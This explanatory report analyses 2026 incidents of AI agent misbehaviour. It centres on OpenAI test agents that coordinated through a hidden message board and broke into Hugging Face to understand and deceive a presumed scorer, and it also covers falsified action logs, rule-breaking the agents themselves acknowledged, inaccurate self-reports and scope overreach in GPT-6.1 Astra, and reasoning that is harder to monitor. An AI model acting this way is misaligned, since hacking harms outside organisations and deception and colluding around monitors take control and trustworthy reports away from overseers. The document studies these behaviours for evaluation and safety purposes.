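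A fall in the number of incidents a developer detects does not by itself show that misbehaviour has fallen, because the developer may be detecting a smaller share of it. Suppose a developer detects 100 incidents with one model, which is 80% of the 125 that occurred. With the next model it detects 50. If it still detects 80% of incidents, the total has fallen by half, to about 63. If the new model is better at hiding its misbehaviour and the developer detects only 40%, the total is still 125.

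METR's argument is weaker as a reason for confidence in GPT-5.6 Sol, because a developer that catches overt cheating may not catch a model that is trying hard to hide something. That depends on how similar overt cheating is to deliberate concealment, just as the value of testing with planted faults depends on how similar they are to natural ones. METR notes that some of the incidents it learned about already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. It adds that a traditional evaluation before release can't establish whether models are only getting better at evading monitoring, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

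The next model, GPT-6 Astra, came close to the case METR had described. In September OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence included a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI had also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor.

These findings don't show that Astra was hiding anything. A fall in recorded violations is better evidence of improvement than a fall in written admissions would be, because a log of actions doesn't depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. But if an evaluator has to read the reasoning to recognise a violation, for instance because the action itself looks innocent, they would have less evidence with Astra than with its predecessor.

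Public reports of incidents are an unreliable guide to how often they happen. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several from 2026. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had hacked three organisations, after its staff had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs. Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test in May. The behaviour therefore occurs in models from more than one developer. A company that has disclosed no incidents may still have had some, since it may have searched less thoroughly or not published what it found.

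### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In the best-documented incident, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to establish what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment from the company, and agreed that it could remove non-public information from their account.

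OpenAI had given the agents exercises from ExploitGym, a test of how well a system can exploit flaws in software. ExploitGym estimates that about 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the way the exercise demands. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of those later joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, although an outsider might guess that they wanted to steal the answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers without doing the exercises, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for it. They hoped that data held by Hugging Face would help them understand and deceive this scorer. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents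 could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had.

The agents already had the answers, but they broke into another company to solve a problem that didn't exist. This explanation would be very difficult to reach from their actions alone, because it rests on a false belief. Their written reasoning made the break-in understandable, which shows how useful such text can be, even though it has proved incomplete in experiments with hints.

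The agents also knew they were being tested and wrote about it at length, and their beliefs about the scoring led them to behave much worse. Evaluators usually worry about the opposite effect, that models will behave better when they know they are being tested.

### How sure the explanation is

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their raw reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimate that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

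The researchers had AI agents label every motive expressed by each of the 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour.

| Motive expressed for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the exercise, or records of other attempts at it | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
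| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the labelling agent had to pick one primary motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% of them and finding solutions or other records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues consider these two motives hard to separate, and they did not have time to check the labels carefully.

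The formula for correcting a judge's errors shows roughly how much this matters. If the labeller caught every agent that wanted information about the scorer, but also gave this label to half of the agents that didn't, the true figure would be 94 out of 100 instead of 97. If it gave the label to 90% of the agents without this motive, the true figure would be 70. The conclusion that most of these agents were interested in the scorer therefore holds even if the labeller is quite inaccurate. The ranking of primary motives is more sensitive to labelling errors, because it depends on a choice between two overlapping motives.

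The sample is also limited because these 100 agents joined when the attack was well under way, and over 90% of the agents then active on the board quickly took part. The 100 agents' reasons for joining may differ from those of the few that started the attack.

The labeller is a reason for caution. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. They found that the labeller often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may be too charitable. It also made errors that they didn't notice for some time. They saw no case of it lying to them, but are not confident they would have caught one. They also couldn't query the main model in the attack, an internal research model, so they couldn't rerun a situation to test an explanation.

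The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts expressed interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out that they missed more skilful falsifications. The agents said they aimed to deceive the automatic scorer, not people, and they seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning. The record of actions is usually more credible than the reasoning, but it is less credible here because some of the agents had gained partial control of the log.

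### Motives, habits and training

Some of the agents' actions support what they wrote about their motives. Many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own exercise, and some ended their own runs early to give the others information about the scorer. An action that requires a sacrifice is usually better evidence of a motive than a statement is. But several of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances, so the sacrifice may have seemed small to them.

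Even a real sacrifice has more than one possible explanation. The agents may have wanted to help each other, and some described this as altruism. They may also have been following a habit from training. One OpenAI researcher pointed out to the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and an agent with that training might treat a request on the message board as an instruction. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goals and ways of pursuing them. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare models that had this training with otherwise similar models that didn't.

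There is stronger evidence that the agents knew they were breaking the rules. The investigators searched 10 to 30 transcripts for signs of this and found that agents often acknowledged it. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts seldom changed what an agent did, although one agent refused to take part and another stopped a plan to email a researcher under false pretences.

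Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how this behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The terms of the investigation excluded these questions. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations to answer them, for instance by tracing misbehaviour to the training runs that rewarded it. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

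The transcripts give a good account of what the agents were trying to achieve in July, but they don't explain why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would attack another company to achieve it. A developer that wants to prevent the next incident needs to know both.

With fewer records, investigators may not be able to tell whose agents were responsible. In September, AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. KTVU reported that Transluce, which studied the attempts, was not confident enough to attribute them to OpenAI but found the tactics consistent with earlier activity it had attributed to the company. Similar tactics are evidence of OpenAI's involvement only to the extent that other developers' agents would be less likely to use them. The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta suggest that agents from several companies can break into systems when they have the opportunity.

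### Tests that changed a decision

A developer can act on a model's misbehaviour without knowing its cause. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

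NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model sometimes tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks. It had improved in other respects, and was less likely to give up when a task became hard. This persistence may be related to the problem, because an agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle could also be more likely to do so when the obstacle is a restriction, as the agents with impossible exercises did in July. OpenAI has not said whether it found such a connection.

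Output-only testing is well suited to the faults that OpenAI described. A tester can check whether a model reports its work accurately by comparing its report with a log of its actions, and whether it stays within its authorisation by comparing the log with the instructions. Neither comparison requires a theory about the model's goals, and both can produce a specific transcript that someone else can check. Calling a false report "deceptive" suggests that the model meant to mislead, when it might have made a mistake. A user who relies on the report will be misinformed either way.

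Possible evaluation awareness also matters less when a model fails a test than when it passes. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, OpenAI's results understate the problem, and the decision to hold the model back is even more justified. The results would overstate the problem if the model behaved worse in tests, perhaps because it believed nothing in them was real. The July incident makes that possibility hard to dismiss, but a developer can respond by testing further before release, though this would delay the release.

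All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, and the public has seen very little of it. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the original *Wall Street Journal* account did not name them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Without figures, outsiders can't tell how high the bar was, or whether the model was slightly or much worse than one OpenAI had already released. Scrapping the launch ran against OpenAI's commercial interest, which makes the unfavourable result more credible than a favourable one would be.

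OpenAI had also reacted to its own tests in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), internal evaluations of GPT-6 Astra left the company unable to rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI acted before establishing that the model had these capabilities, which is a sensible way to use capability tests. If a developer waits for proof of danger, every weakness in its elicitation makes the model look safer. Having to rule out danger gives the developer a reason to improve its tests.

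Later decisions rested on other kinds of evidence. In the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks with external tools, after a series of incidents in which its agents had entered systems they should not have. At the end of November, Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work in the meantime. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that it has paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. If so, the delay is evidence of the company's caution rather than of anything its tests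 found.
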